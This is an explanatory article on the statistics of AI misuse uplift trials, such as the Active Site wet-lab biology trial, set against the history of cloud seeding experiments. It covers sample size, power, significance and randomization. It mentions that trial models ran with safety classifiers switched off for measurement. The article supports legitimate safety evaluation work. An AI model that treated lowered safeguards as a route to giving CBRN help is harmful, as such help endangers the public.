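# Detecting small real effects in AI misuse uplift studies, with lessons from cloud seeding

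## What cloud seeding experiments and AI uplift studies try to measure

Cloud seeding means adding small particles to clouds to increase rain or snow. An AI uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without access to an AI model on a task relevant to misuse, such as planning a biological attack. Uplift is how much access to the model changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone.

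Cloud seeding experiments and AI uplift studies share a statistical problem. The effect they try to measure can be real and still be smaller than the ordinary difference between two storms or two people. Cloud seeding researchers have struggled with this since the 1940s, through randomized experiments, reversals and disputes over re-analyzed data. Uplift researchers started in about 2023 and have far fewer studies to draw on. The cloud seeding record can help them if the two problems are alike.

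### How cloud seeding works

Cloud droplets often stay liquid well below 0 °C. This supercooled water usually needs a suitable particle to start it freezing. Once a few ice crystals exist, water evaporates from the droplets and settles on the crystals, because supercooled water has a higher vapor pressure than ice. The crystals grow until they are heavy enough to fall as snow or, if they melt on the way, as rain. A cloud with plenty of supercooled water but few crystals may release little of that water, so seeding supplies more crystals.

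The practical discovery came from the General Electric laboratory in Schenectady, New York. *The Production of Ice Crystals in a Cloud of Supercooled Water Droplets* (Schaefer, 1946) described making small clouds in a freezer at about −15 °C. Laboratory dust and powders such as graphite and talc did not turn these clouds to ice, but a piece of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) did so in less than ten seconds. Dry ice works by being very cold. Schaefer's colleague Bernard Vonnegut reported in 1947 that silver iodide, whose crystal lattice closely resembles ice's, can freeze water that is only a few degrees below 0 °C. Silver iodide is now the usual seeding agent in the United States.

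Schaefer seeded a real cloud with dry ice in November 1946. *Make It Rain* (Harper, 2017) recounts that he scattered three pounds of it along a three-mile line, and within about five minutes the cloud had turned to snow. The flight confirmed the mechanism, but no water reached the ground because the snow evaporated after falling about two thousand feet.

To work out how much rain seeding caused, researchers need to know how much would have fallen without it, which nobody can observe. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this amount baseline precipitation. It is hard to estimate because rain and snow vary so much naturally, and because any extra precipitation may fall where there is no gauge.

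In 1948 the US Weather Bureau set up 55 ground stations over 160 square miles near Wilmington, Ohio, with radar to watch for natural rain. Two weeks in, according to Harper, the staff had found that rain followed seeding only when natural rain was falling within thirty miles, so the seeded clouds might have rained anyway. The bureau therefore credited seeding only when no other cloud nearby was raining, a rule that *Weather On Demand*, a history of rainmaking in Invention & Technology magazine, describes as conservative. The rule guarded against false credit, but it could also miss real effects, because the weather that suits seeding often brings natural rain.

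Better instruments have since shown much of how seeding works. In a 2017 field experiment in Idaho, researchers directly observed ice crystals forming after seeding and falling to the mountain surface. The size of the effect is still uncertain. For winter clouds over mountains, the best understood case, GAO cites estimates from 0 to 20 percent more precipitation, and nobody has explained why the range is so wide.

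### What an uplift study compares

An uplift study also has a missing baseline, because when someone completes a task with an AI model, researchers can't observe whether the same person would have managed with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, therefore defines uplift as the increase a model gives in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse, beyond what public tools provide. Other organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used the term for gains from one model version to the next. When a company reports uplift,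 it helps to check which meaning it is using.

The uplift a study measures depends heavily on who takes part. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum level of education for each field. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If so, a trial of novices could miss the group that matters most.

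The control arm normally gets the internet without AI. The AI arm gets one or more models, and in some trials the internet as well. The outcome measured varies widely between studies. Researchers may ask experts to rate a plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which arm it came from. They may also count correct answers to problems on a computer or, as in the 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, put people in a wet lab and test what they produce. Expert ratings cost less to collect than laboratory results, but disagreements between raters add noise. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from these different kinds of study.

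Release decisions depend on the results of uplift studies. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release and safeguards to capability thresholds, several of which concern help to non-experts. Gupta and colleagues report that their findings informed such decisions. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes uplift studies as a growing influence on decisions about AI.

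*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends instead describing in rich detail how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice. That may be true of regulators, but a company with a threshold in its safety framework does face something close to one, and it cannot determine the size of the uplift from a description of how people used a model.

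### The statistical terms, in one invented example

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people, 100 to an internet arm and 100 to an AI arm. Twenty people in the internet arm complete the task, compared with 28 in the AI arm.

The estimated **effect** is the difference, 8 percentage points. As a risk ratio, it is 28/20, or 1.4. Ratios can mislead when the starting point is low. GAO gives the example of an extra 0.2 inches of rain, which is a 200 percent gain for a storm that would have brought 0.1 inches but a 20 percent gain for one that would have brought an inch. About 20 of the 28 people who succeeded in the AI arm would presumably have succeeded without the model, but nobody can tell which 20, just as nobody can tell which raindrops came from seeding.

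Another 200 people would have given slightly different counts. The **standard error** measures how much the estimate would typically move from one such trial to the next. For a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n people in each arm, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.20 × 0.80)/100 + (0.28 × 0.72)/100] ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. The estimate of 8 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors away from zero.

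The **p-value** is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Here it is about 0.18 counting differences in either direction, or about 0.09 counting only those in favor of AI. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the model has no effect.

A 95% **confidence interval** runs about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, in this case from −4 to +20 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, but it also includes a rise from 20% to 40%, which would double the success rate. Researchers could accurately report that the trial found no significant uplift, but they would be wrong to conclude from it that there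 was no uplift.

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how plausible each size of effect was before the trial, and updates it with the data. The result is a 95% **credible interval**, which contains the true effect with 95% probability if the prior and the statistical model are right. With a prior that treats all effects as equally plausible, the credible interval here is again about −4 to +20, and the probability that AI helped at all is 91%. With a skeptical prior, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate shrinks to about 3 points, the interval narrows to −4 to +11, and the probability falls to 80%. The 91% probability sounds like much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.18, but both describe the same 28 and 20 people.

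When the true effect is zero, the 0.05 rule still gives a significant result, called a **false positive**, in about one trial in twenty. A **false negative** is a non-significant result when the effect is real. If the true success rates were exactly 20% and 28%, a trial of this size would give a false negative about three times in four.

The same applies to seeding, with storms in place of people and inches of precipitation in place of successes. One study GAO reviewed found an average increase of 3 percent over 118 randomized cases, but the researchers could not distinguish that increase from zero.

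### How far the comparison goes

In both fields, background variation is large compared with the effect researchers hope to find. WMO (2025), the current statement of the World Meteorological Organization, attributes the success of winter mountain seeding partly to the constrained motion of those clouds. In more turbulent storms, natural variability largely masks any trace of seeding. Uplift trials have similar variability because participants differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI.

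Both fields also began with a convincing demonstration under controlled conditions. Schaefer seeded a cloud in a freezer, and AI models outscored experts on written biology tests. Meteorologists objected in the 1940s that a freezer was a poor guide to the open atmosphere, and a written test may be a similarly poor guide to what a novice can do with a model's advice. Finding out whether the effect holds outside those conditions takes many trials, and both seedable storms and people who can spend weeks in a laboratory are scarce and expensive.

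Cloud seeding and AI uplift studies may need different standards of proof because the more serious error differs between them. A water agency that believes a false positive wastes money on seeding that doesn't work, while an AI company that believes a false negative may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

The comparison is weakest in how the units behave, because people, unlike storms, may act differently when they are in the control arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or pick up information from people in the other arm. Search engines also now include AI-written text. Each of these would give the control arm some of the treatment, which would tend to make real uplift look smaller.

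People also learn as they work on a task. In one comparison by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. The researchers counted the improvement as the model's contribution to revision. But no group revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work. The study's other comparison avoids this problem because separate groups planned from scratch with and without a model.

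The treatment is also far less stable in AI uplift studies than in cloud seeding. Silver iodide has not changed since Vonnegut tested it, so researchers can extend a seeding experiment to include more storms. WMO (2001) advised that very weak signals may call for experiments of five to over ten years. An uplift study that ran for that long would no longer describe a current model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted four new frontier models launched during a single trial, and noted that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

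The effect of AI assistance may not be small, either. Seeding cannot extract more water than the cloud and the surrounding air contain, but AI assistance has no comparable limit. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Researchers do not need the methods developed for cloud seeding to detect an effect that large. Those methods are useful where uplift is modest or unclear, so far mostly in physical laboratory work and some written planning exercises.

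Finally, a rain gauge directly measures the rain that a water agency wants, whereas uplift researchers always score a substitute for an attack, either a plan or a harmless laboratory task. Even a perfectly precise estimate doesn't show how well that score reflects the real danger.

### Timeline

| Date | Field | Study or event |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Cloud seeding | Schaefer's freezer experiments and first seeding flight |
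| 1947 | Cloud seeding | Vonnegut's silver iodide; start of Project Cirrus, General Electric's military-funded program |
| 1948 | Cloud seeding | US Weather Bureau's Cloud Physics Project |
| 1953 | Cloud seeding | US Advisory Committee on Weather Control |
| 1960 | Cloud seeding | Project Whitetop, Missouri |
| 1961 | Cloud seeding | First Israeli randomized experiment |
| 2013–2020 | Cloud seeding | Israel 4 |
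| 2017 | Cloud seeding | Idaho field experiment on winter mountain clouds |
| 2018 | Cloud seeding | Results of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project |
| 2023 | AI uplift | MIT classroom exercise with chatbots |
| 2024 | AI uplift | OpenAI's study of 100 participants; RAND's red-team exercise |
| 2025 | AI uplift | Active Site's wet-lab trial (results in February 2026) |
| 2026 | AI uplift | Computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues; four-domain planning study by Gupta and colleagues |

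## How noise and sample size decide what a study can find

### Fifty-two clouds over Florida

In 1968 and 1970, scientists at the US government's Experimental Meteorology Laboratory ran a randomized seeding experiment on single clouds over south Florida. They picked 52 suitable clouds, seeded 26 with silver iodide and left 26 unseeded as controls. Joanne Simpson, Anthony Olsen and Jane Eden analyzed the rainfall in a 1975 paper. Teachers still use the data to show students how to handle skewed measurements, in which most values are small and a few are very large.

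Olsen (1973), in *Development and Comparison of Bayesian and Classical Statistical Methods*, listed the rainfall from every cloud. The seeded clouds averaged 442 acre-feet and the controls 165. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) But three of the 26 seeded clouds produced 53% of the seeded group's rain, and two of the controls produced nearly half of the control group's. Without its wettest cloud, the seeded group would have averaged 350. The medians were much lower than the averages, at 222 for the seeded clouds and 44 for the controls.

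The clouds varied so much that the difference of 277 acre-feet between the averages has a standard error of about 139, which puts it only two standard errors from zero. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 4.7*, an exercise in an online statistics textbook, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.054. The exercise also repeats the test on the logarithms of the rainfall. On a log scale, the step from 10 to 100 acre-feet is as big as the step from 100 to 1,000, so one very rainy cloud has much less effect on the average. The two-sided p-value falls to about 0.014, and the estimate becomes a ratio, with seeded clouds giving about 3.1 times as much rain as unseeded ones (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7).

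Both analyses use the same clouds, but raw averages reflect the total amount of water, which is what a water agency wants to know. Logs compare typical clouds instead. Uplift researchers face the same choice when experts score attack plans. If they are worried about the rare participant who does extremely well, a method that shrinks extreme scores may hide that participant's result.

Logs also don't work for zeros. Olsen lists one control cloud with no rain, which Runestone Academy gives as 1.0 acre-foot. Using 0.1 instead would have raised the estimated ratio from 3.1 to 3.4. The textbook exercise also describes the sample as 52 days, but according to Olsen the scientists usually studied several clouds in quick succession on one day. An analysis that treats all 52 clouds as independent ignores the weather shared by clouds on the same day.

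Simpson and Pezier (1971), in *Outline of a Bayesian Approach to the EML Multiple Cloud Seeding Experiments*, concluded that seeding had more than tripled the rain from single clouds. They needed 52 clouds to establish even an effect that large, and they warned that the next experiment would have too few cases for conventional statistics. That experiment compared whole days, with many clouds seeded over a large area. It could not start until the tomato harvest ended, because even light rain ruins tomatoes during picking, and after July 15 the aircraft were needed for the hurricane program. In 1970 this left 21 working days, only six of which gave usable cases. Olsen had seven seeded days and four randomized control days to analyze from the 1970 to 1972 seasons.

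### How many people a trial needs

Researchers can work out before a trial how many people they need. For two success rates, a standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates that researchers expect in the internet arm and the AI arm. The bottom of the fraction is the effect squared, so an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people to detect. The square brackets contain the noise. There, p(1 − p) measures how much individual outcomes vary, and it is largest when half the people succeed.

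The term z_α is the number of standard errors an estimate must be from zero to count as significant. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which is used when only an improvement counts. If the true effect were exactly at that threshold, about half of all trials would miss it by chance. To make misses rarer, the true effect must exceed the threshold by z_β standard errors, which is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

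Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives the rule of thumb in Gelman and Carlin (2014), *Beyond Power Calculations*, that a study has 80% power if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The invented trial in the previous section, with true success rates of 20% and 28%, had 100 people per arm but would need about 440 for 80% power.

A similar calculation works for rainfall, with twice the variance of log rainfall in place of the square brackets. If clouds vary as much as they did in Florida, researchers need about 35 clouds per group to detect a tripling of rain with 80% power. To detect a 20% increase, the top of the range that the US audit office gives for winter seeding, they would need about 1,200 per group. Winter storms over mountains vary less than Florida cumulus clouds, so studies of them could probably use smaller groups. The Florida experiment was still far too small to detect a 20%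 increase.

### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran its wet-lab trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 76 to an internet arm and 77 to an AI arm, which had the internet as well as models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using AI models before learning which arm they were in.

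The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The primary endpoint was success at all three middle tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which arm a sample came from.

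| Outcome | Internet arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
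| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The primary result depends on the nine people who succeeded, five in the internet arm and four in the AI arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing a result like this. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

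The strongest sign of uplift was in cell culture. In the full analysis, which kept all 153 people in their assigned arms, the difference narrowly missed significance. Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, limited to the 128 people who stuck with the study, in most cases by attending at least 35 sessions. In that analysis, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm succeeded (80%), against 40 of 64 in the internet arm (63%), a risk ratio of 1.28 with a p-value of 0.025. The AI arm also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner.

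The per-protocol analysis gave a lower p-value than the full analysis but almost the same risk ratio, so the lower p-value doesn't reflect a larger relative effect. It also selects people by their attendance after assignment, and if having a model affected who kept coming, the two groups of 64 may not be comparable. The full analysis is safer, and it suggests some uplift in cell culture but doesn't establish it. A trial designed to detect a rise from 55% to 69% with 80% power would need about 157 people per arm, twice as many as this one had.

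### Why 153 people were too few

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, and they wanted 90% power with a one-sided 5% test. The formula above gives about 72 people per arm for those figures. A common variant, which pools the two success rates when setting the significance threshold, gives the 75 they used.

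The study's planning assumptions were wrong mainly about how hard the tasks were. The predicted success rate for the internet arm was nearly right for cell culture, at 53%, but far too high for molecular cloning (58.5% predicted, 18% observed) and virus production (42% predicted, 12% observed). Errors like these compound when an endpoint requires success at several tasks.

The table below gives the number of people per arm that the formula requires for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test.

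| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 2.1 | 52 |
| 18.8% (planned) | 26.3% | 1.4 | 380 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 19.8% | 3 | 78 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 13.2% | 2 | 250 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 9.2% | 1.4 | 1,290 |

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take 2.49² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066², or about 250 participants per arm. A two-sided test would need nearly 320. With a baseline of 6.6%, a study of roughly the size that Active Site ran had a good chance of detecting a tripling. Even if the planned baseline had been right, the trial would have been much too small to detect a risk ratio of 1.4, because it was sized on the assumption that AI would more than double the success rate.

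Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so with a baseline success rate of 6.6%, these ratios mean success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm. The formula gives similar power figures, 34% and 67%. The test they ran probably had lower power. They had planned an ordinary test for two proportions, but because so few people succeeded, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts. They made the switch before seeing the results by arm.

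Statisticians often object to power calculations done after a trial because people tend to plug in the effect they just observed, which adds no new information. Hong and colleagues instead used the observed baseline and chose the effects separately, so their figure of 36% fairly describes how weak the trial was.

This weakness also makes the lower success rate in the AI arm poor evidence that AI doesn't help. If AI truly raised the success rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, the AI arm in a trial of this size would still have fewer successes than the internet arm about 22% of the time. If AI doubled the rate, this would happen about 6% of the time.

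Experts had also expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success in the internet arm and 27% in the AI arm. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had about 77% power.

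The trial refuted the forecasters' prediction of the difference in success rates, but not of the ratio between them. They predicted a difference of 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's 95% interval of −9.9 to +6.9. As a ratio, they predicted 2.25, which is below the interval's upper limit of 2.62. The results are good evidence that few novices could finish this sequence in eight weeks, with or without a mid-2025 model, but much weaker evidence about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances. The multiplier might matter more to someone estimating the risk from many would-be attackers with more time.

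### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

A small study can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. Gelman and Carlin give an example from a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls among their first-born children, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but other research on the sex ratio suggests that real differences are well under 1 point. The standard error was 3.3 points, so an estimate had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Even if the true difference had been a full point, a significant result would have overstated it eightfold on average and had the wrong sign 19% of the time.

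A Type S (sign) error is an estimate in the wrong direction, and a Type M (magnitude) error is an estimate of the wrong size. To calculate how often these errors happen, researchers assume a true effect based on evidence from outside the study, imagine repeating the study many times, and look only at the repeats that reach significance. The next table applies this method to the invented trial with 100 people per arm, a 20% baseline and a two-sided 5% test.

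| True success rate with AI | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6% | 16% | 6.8 times |
| 24% | 10% | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 28% | 26% | 0.2% | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 89% | almost none | 1.1 times |

The exaggeration comes from the significance threshold. The standard error here is about 6 points, so an estimate has to reach nearly 12 points to count as significant. If AI really adds 2 points, a trial can cross that threshold only if chance adds about 10 more, or shifts the estimate so far the other way that AI appears to have a large negative effect. Estimates with the wrong sign are mainly a problem when power is very low, but exaggeration is already substantial at 26% power.

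The Florida cloud experiment was vulnerable to the same problem. With 52 clouds analyzed on the log scale, the estimated ratio of seeded to unseeded rainfall had to be about 2.5 or more to be significant. If seeding really added 20%, any significant estimate of the increase would have been many times too large. The reported tripling may be correct, but researchers could not tell from this experiment whether it was real or a lucky overestimate of a smaller effect.

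*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later paper in a psychology methods journal, questions whether these error rates are useful. It accepts that significant results can be inflated but argues that researchers have better tools, such as testing against the smallest effect of interest and reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant.

 

In the Active Site trial, five participants in the internet arm succeeded, so the AI arm would have needed 13 successes for a significant result. The smallest estimate that could have been significant was therefore a risk ratio of about 2.6, and any significant result would have shown a large uplift, whatever the true effect was.

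Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use the Type M and Type S calculations because he doesn't want to summarize evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's 2014 paper had recommended them both before and after data collection. They disagree about which numbers researchers should report, but neither disputes that selecting significant results from small studies inflates the estimates.

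For an AI company, an inflated estimate is less dangerous than a missed effect, but it can lead to one later. If researchers plan their next trial around an exaggerated effect, they will recruit too few people and probably find nothing significant. They may then conclude that the uplift has gone away.

### Baselines that are too low or too high

A high baseline success rate can make an effect just as hard to detect as the low one in the Active Site trial did. The figures below give the number of people needed per arm for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test, assuming that AI doubles the odds of success.

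| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,890 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 404 |
| 20% | 33% | 133 |
| 50% | 67% | 105 |
| 80% | 89% | 203 |
| 95% | 97% | 755 |

When almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, the comparison between arms depends on a handful of people. A high success rate also leaves little room for improvement. In the Active Site trial, 78% of the internet arm passed the pipetting task, so the risk ratio would have been only 1.29 even if everyone in the AI arm had passed.

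Researchers can raise or lower the baseline by changing the task, the time limit or the participants, but doing so also changes what they measure. Active Site chose the full sequence because making the virus requires success at every step. The single tasks, especially cell culture, had more convenient success rates, but success at one is a less direct sign of danger.

A pilot should therefore measure how often people succeed without AI, under the same conditions and time limit as the main trial. A small pilot can only estimate this roughly. If nobody succeeds in a pilot of ten, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Even the full Active Site trial, in which five of the 76 people in the internet arm succeeded, leaves a 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for the baseline. To detect a doubling, a repeat of the trial would need about 630 people per arm if the baseline is at the bottom of that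 range and about 100 if it is at the top.

Pilots can also expose problems with the scoring. Hong and colleagues had to let people move on with a looser pipetting standard from the second day because so few were passing. They also lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which arm. They did this because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold comfortably. Neither change looks improper, but a larger pilot with real novices might have caught both problems.

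A pilot can't reliably estimate the uplift itself. Gelman and Carlin warn that estimates from small samples are noisy, and that the ones that attract attention are usually too large. They also object to planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be even smaller. That objection has less force when a company plans its trial around the smallest uplift that would change its release decision, because missing a smaller uplift would not change what the company did.

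Researchers can also guard against a wrong baseline by checking the overall success rate partway through a trial, without separating the results by arm, and recruiting more people if the rate is lower than expected. Active Site could not easily have done this because all 153 participants started together and worked through the same eight weeks. Admitting people in several waves would make it possible, but the trial would take longer and new models would be more likely to come out before it ended.

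Newer models have since overtaken those in the Active Site trial, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the ones the participants used. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, describes improvements on 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data between two models, both newer than the trial. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to mid-2025 models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. If current models help novices much more, a repeat of the same size would have a better chance of detecting it, since about 78 people per arm are enough to find a tripling from a 6.6% baseline.

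## Why random assignment matters and how it goes wrong

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the groups that existed before treatment. Random assignment, which cloud seeders didn't use at first, addresses this problem. If chance alone decides which storms get silver iodide, or which people get a model, nobody's judgment about the storms or the people can bias the comparison.

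### Seeding by the calendar

Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, led the General Electric research in which Schaefer and Vonnegut discovered how to seed clouds. Starting in December 1949, his team released silver iodide from a generator near Socorro, New Mexico, on the same days each week. He reasoned that if seeding affected the weather, rainfall downwind should follow a weekly cycle. He found such a cycle as far away as the Ohio Valley and attributed it to the generator. Langmuir's claims astonished and angered meteorologists, according to Invention & Technology, but he still got hearings in Congress and the Pentagon because of his reputation.

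Rain can naturally fall into a roughly weekly rhythm, and it had done so in years before anyone seeded clouds. While such a rhythm lasts, each new week that matches the seeding schedule looks like further evidence that seeding works, but the weeks aren't independent, so together they amount to only one coincidence. If Langmuir had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to run the generator, a natural cycle could have matched his schedule only by chance, and he could have calculated the probability of such a match.

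Commercial seeders had a different problem, because they seeded whenever conditions looked good and kept no unseeded storms for comparison. The US Advisory Committee on Weather Control still had to evaluate their projects, so its staff used historical regressions. They worked out how rain in a target area had related to rain in a nearby control area in the years before seeding. They then used the control area's rain during seeded storms to predict what the target would have received without seeding, and counted any excess as a gain. In its final report of 1957, the committee estimated a gain of 10 to 15 percent for winter storms over western mountains but detected none in flatter country.

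The statisticians K. A. Brownlee, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott objected to treating this excess as an effect of seeding. Suppose that storms from the southwest naturally bring the target 20% more rain than the regression predicts, and storms from the northwest bring 20% less. The two kinds were equally common in the historical record, so the regression is right on average. If three-quarters of the seeded storms come from the southwest, the target will get 10% more rain than predicted even if the silver iodide does nothing. The committee's estimate might still have been correct, but its method couldn't rule out that the excess came from a different mix of storms.

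Hsu and Changnon, in *Using Historical Data to Evaluate Two Large-Area Operational Seeding Projects*, partly solved this problem by comparing whole months and seasons. These included both seeded and unseeded days, so it no longer mattered which days the seeders had picked, but the test was weaker. They also considered Brownlee's question of whether the old relation between target and control would have held in the seeded years. In the worst case researchers had simulated, historical regressions gave false positives twice as often as they should, so Hsu and Changnon advised halving the significance threshold. They found no significant change in seasonal rainfall in either the Kansas or the Oklahoma project.

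The meteorologist Roscoe Braham estimated that about half of US spending on cloud seeding in 1979 still went to privately sponsored projects without random assignment. Farmers who pay for seeding want every suitable cloud seeded. In *Piggyback Weather Experimentation*, Gabriel and Changnon proposed a compromise in which every cloud gets some treatment and only the dose, the material or the place of delivery is randomized. An AI company could likewise randomize people between two models or two sets of safeguards. That would fairly measure the difference between them, but not the uplift over the internet alone.

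### Project Whitetop

Brownlee then helped design an experiment himself. He and William Kruskal, another University of Chicago statistician, advised Braham's group on Project Whitetop, which ran near West Plains, Missouri, in the summers of 1960 to 1964. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Braham (1979) recalls that the group hoped to avoid the criticisms of the previous decade but met new ones. The Journal of the American Statistical Association printed his article with comments from several statisticians, including Neyman and Scott, who had spent years re-analyzing his data at Berkeley.

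The experimental area was a circle 60 miles in radius, with a radar at the center and 49 recording rain gauges. Early each morning, staff used balloon soundings to judge whether the day would bring suitable clouds. If so, they chose where to put a 30-mile seeding line on the upwind side of the circle. Braham says they made the random draw only after these decisions. The draw assigned 102 days to seeding and 96 to no seeding. On seeded days, three light aircraft released silver iodide along the line for six hours.

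Braham also kept the rainfall measurements away from his own staff, who knew which days they had seeded. Wayne Decker of the University of Missouri processed the gauge records. For each day he computed average rainfall in the target, the area under the drifting plume of silver iodide, and in the control, the rest of the circle. He did not learn which days had been seeded until he had finished.

In four of the five years, both areas had less rain on seeded days than on unseeded days. Braham considered whether seeding might have reduced rain in the target area, with some silver iodide spilling over into the control area, or whether random assignment might have given the seeded group drier days by chance. He leaned toward chance. The target area already allowed for uncertainty about where the plume went, a model of cloud growth predicted slightly taller clouds on seeded days, and there was only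 very weak statistical evidence that the overall shortfall was not due to chance.

A fair draw can easily give one group more rain than the other when a few storms bring much of the rain. Suppose that 20 of the 198 days had very heavy storms. If a fair coin decides each day's treatment, the seeded group will get seven or fewer of those 20 days about 13% of the time, leaving 13 or more for the unseeded group. The two groups could still have about the same total number of days.

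### Rain that was missing before seeding began

The Berkeley group first confirmed the shortfall, then looked at how far it extended, using rings 30 miles wide around the center of the circle. Dawkins and Scott (1979), in their comment on Braham's article, describe a not quite significant 19% decrease on seeded days over about 100,000 square miles. The decrease was largest inside the research circle but reached 180 miles in every direction. Meteorologists objected that they knew of no way for seeding to act at such distances, least of all to the west, where the summer weather usually comes from.

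Whitetop's rules required the wind at 4,000 feet to come from between 170 and 340 degrees, roughly from the south round to the north-northwest. Neyman (1979) quotes passages from the project's final report which show that the staff sometimes departed from the rules for selecting days. They included several days that fell just short of the criteria, and at times relied on the judgment of the meteorologist in charge. The Berkeley group therefore split the days into "W-days", when the winds kept to the intended directions until midnight, and "E-days", when at some point they did not. Dawkins and Scott report that seeded E-days had 43% to 63% less rain than unseeded ones, depending on the ring, and that all of these decreases were statistically significant. On W-days no ring had a significant change.

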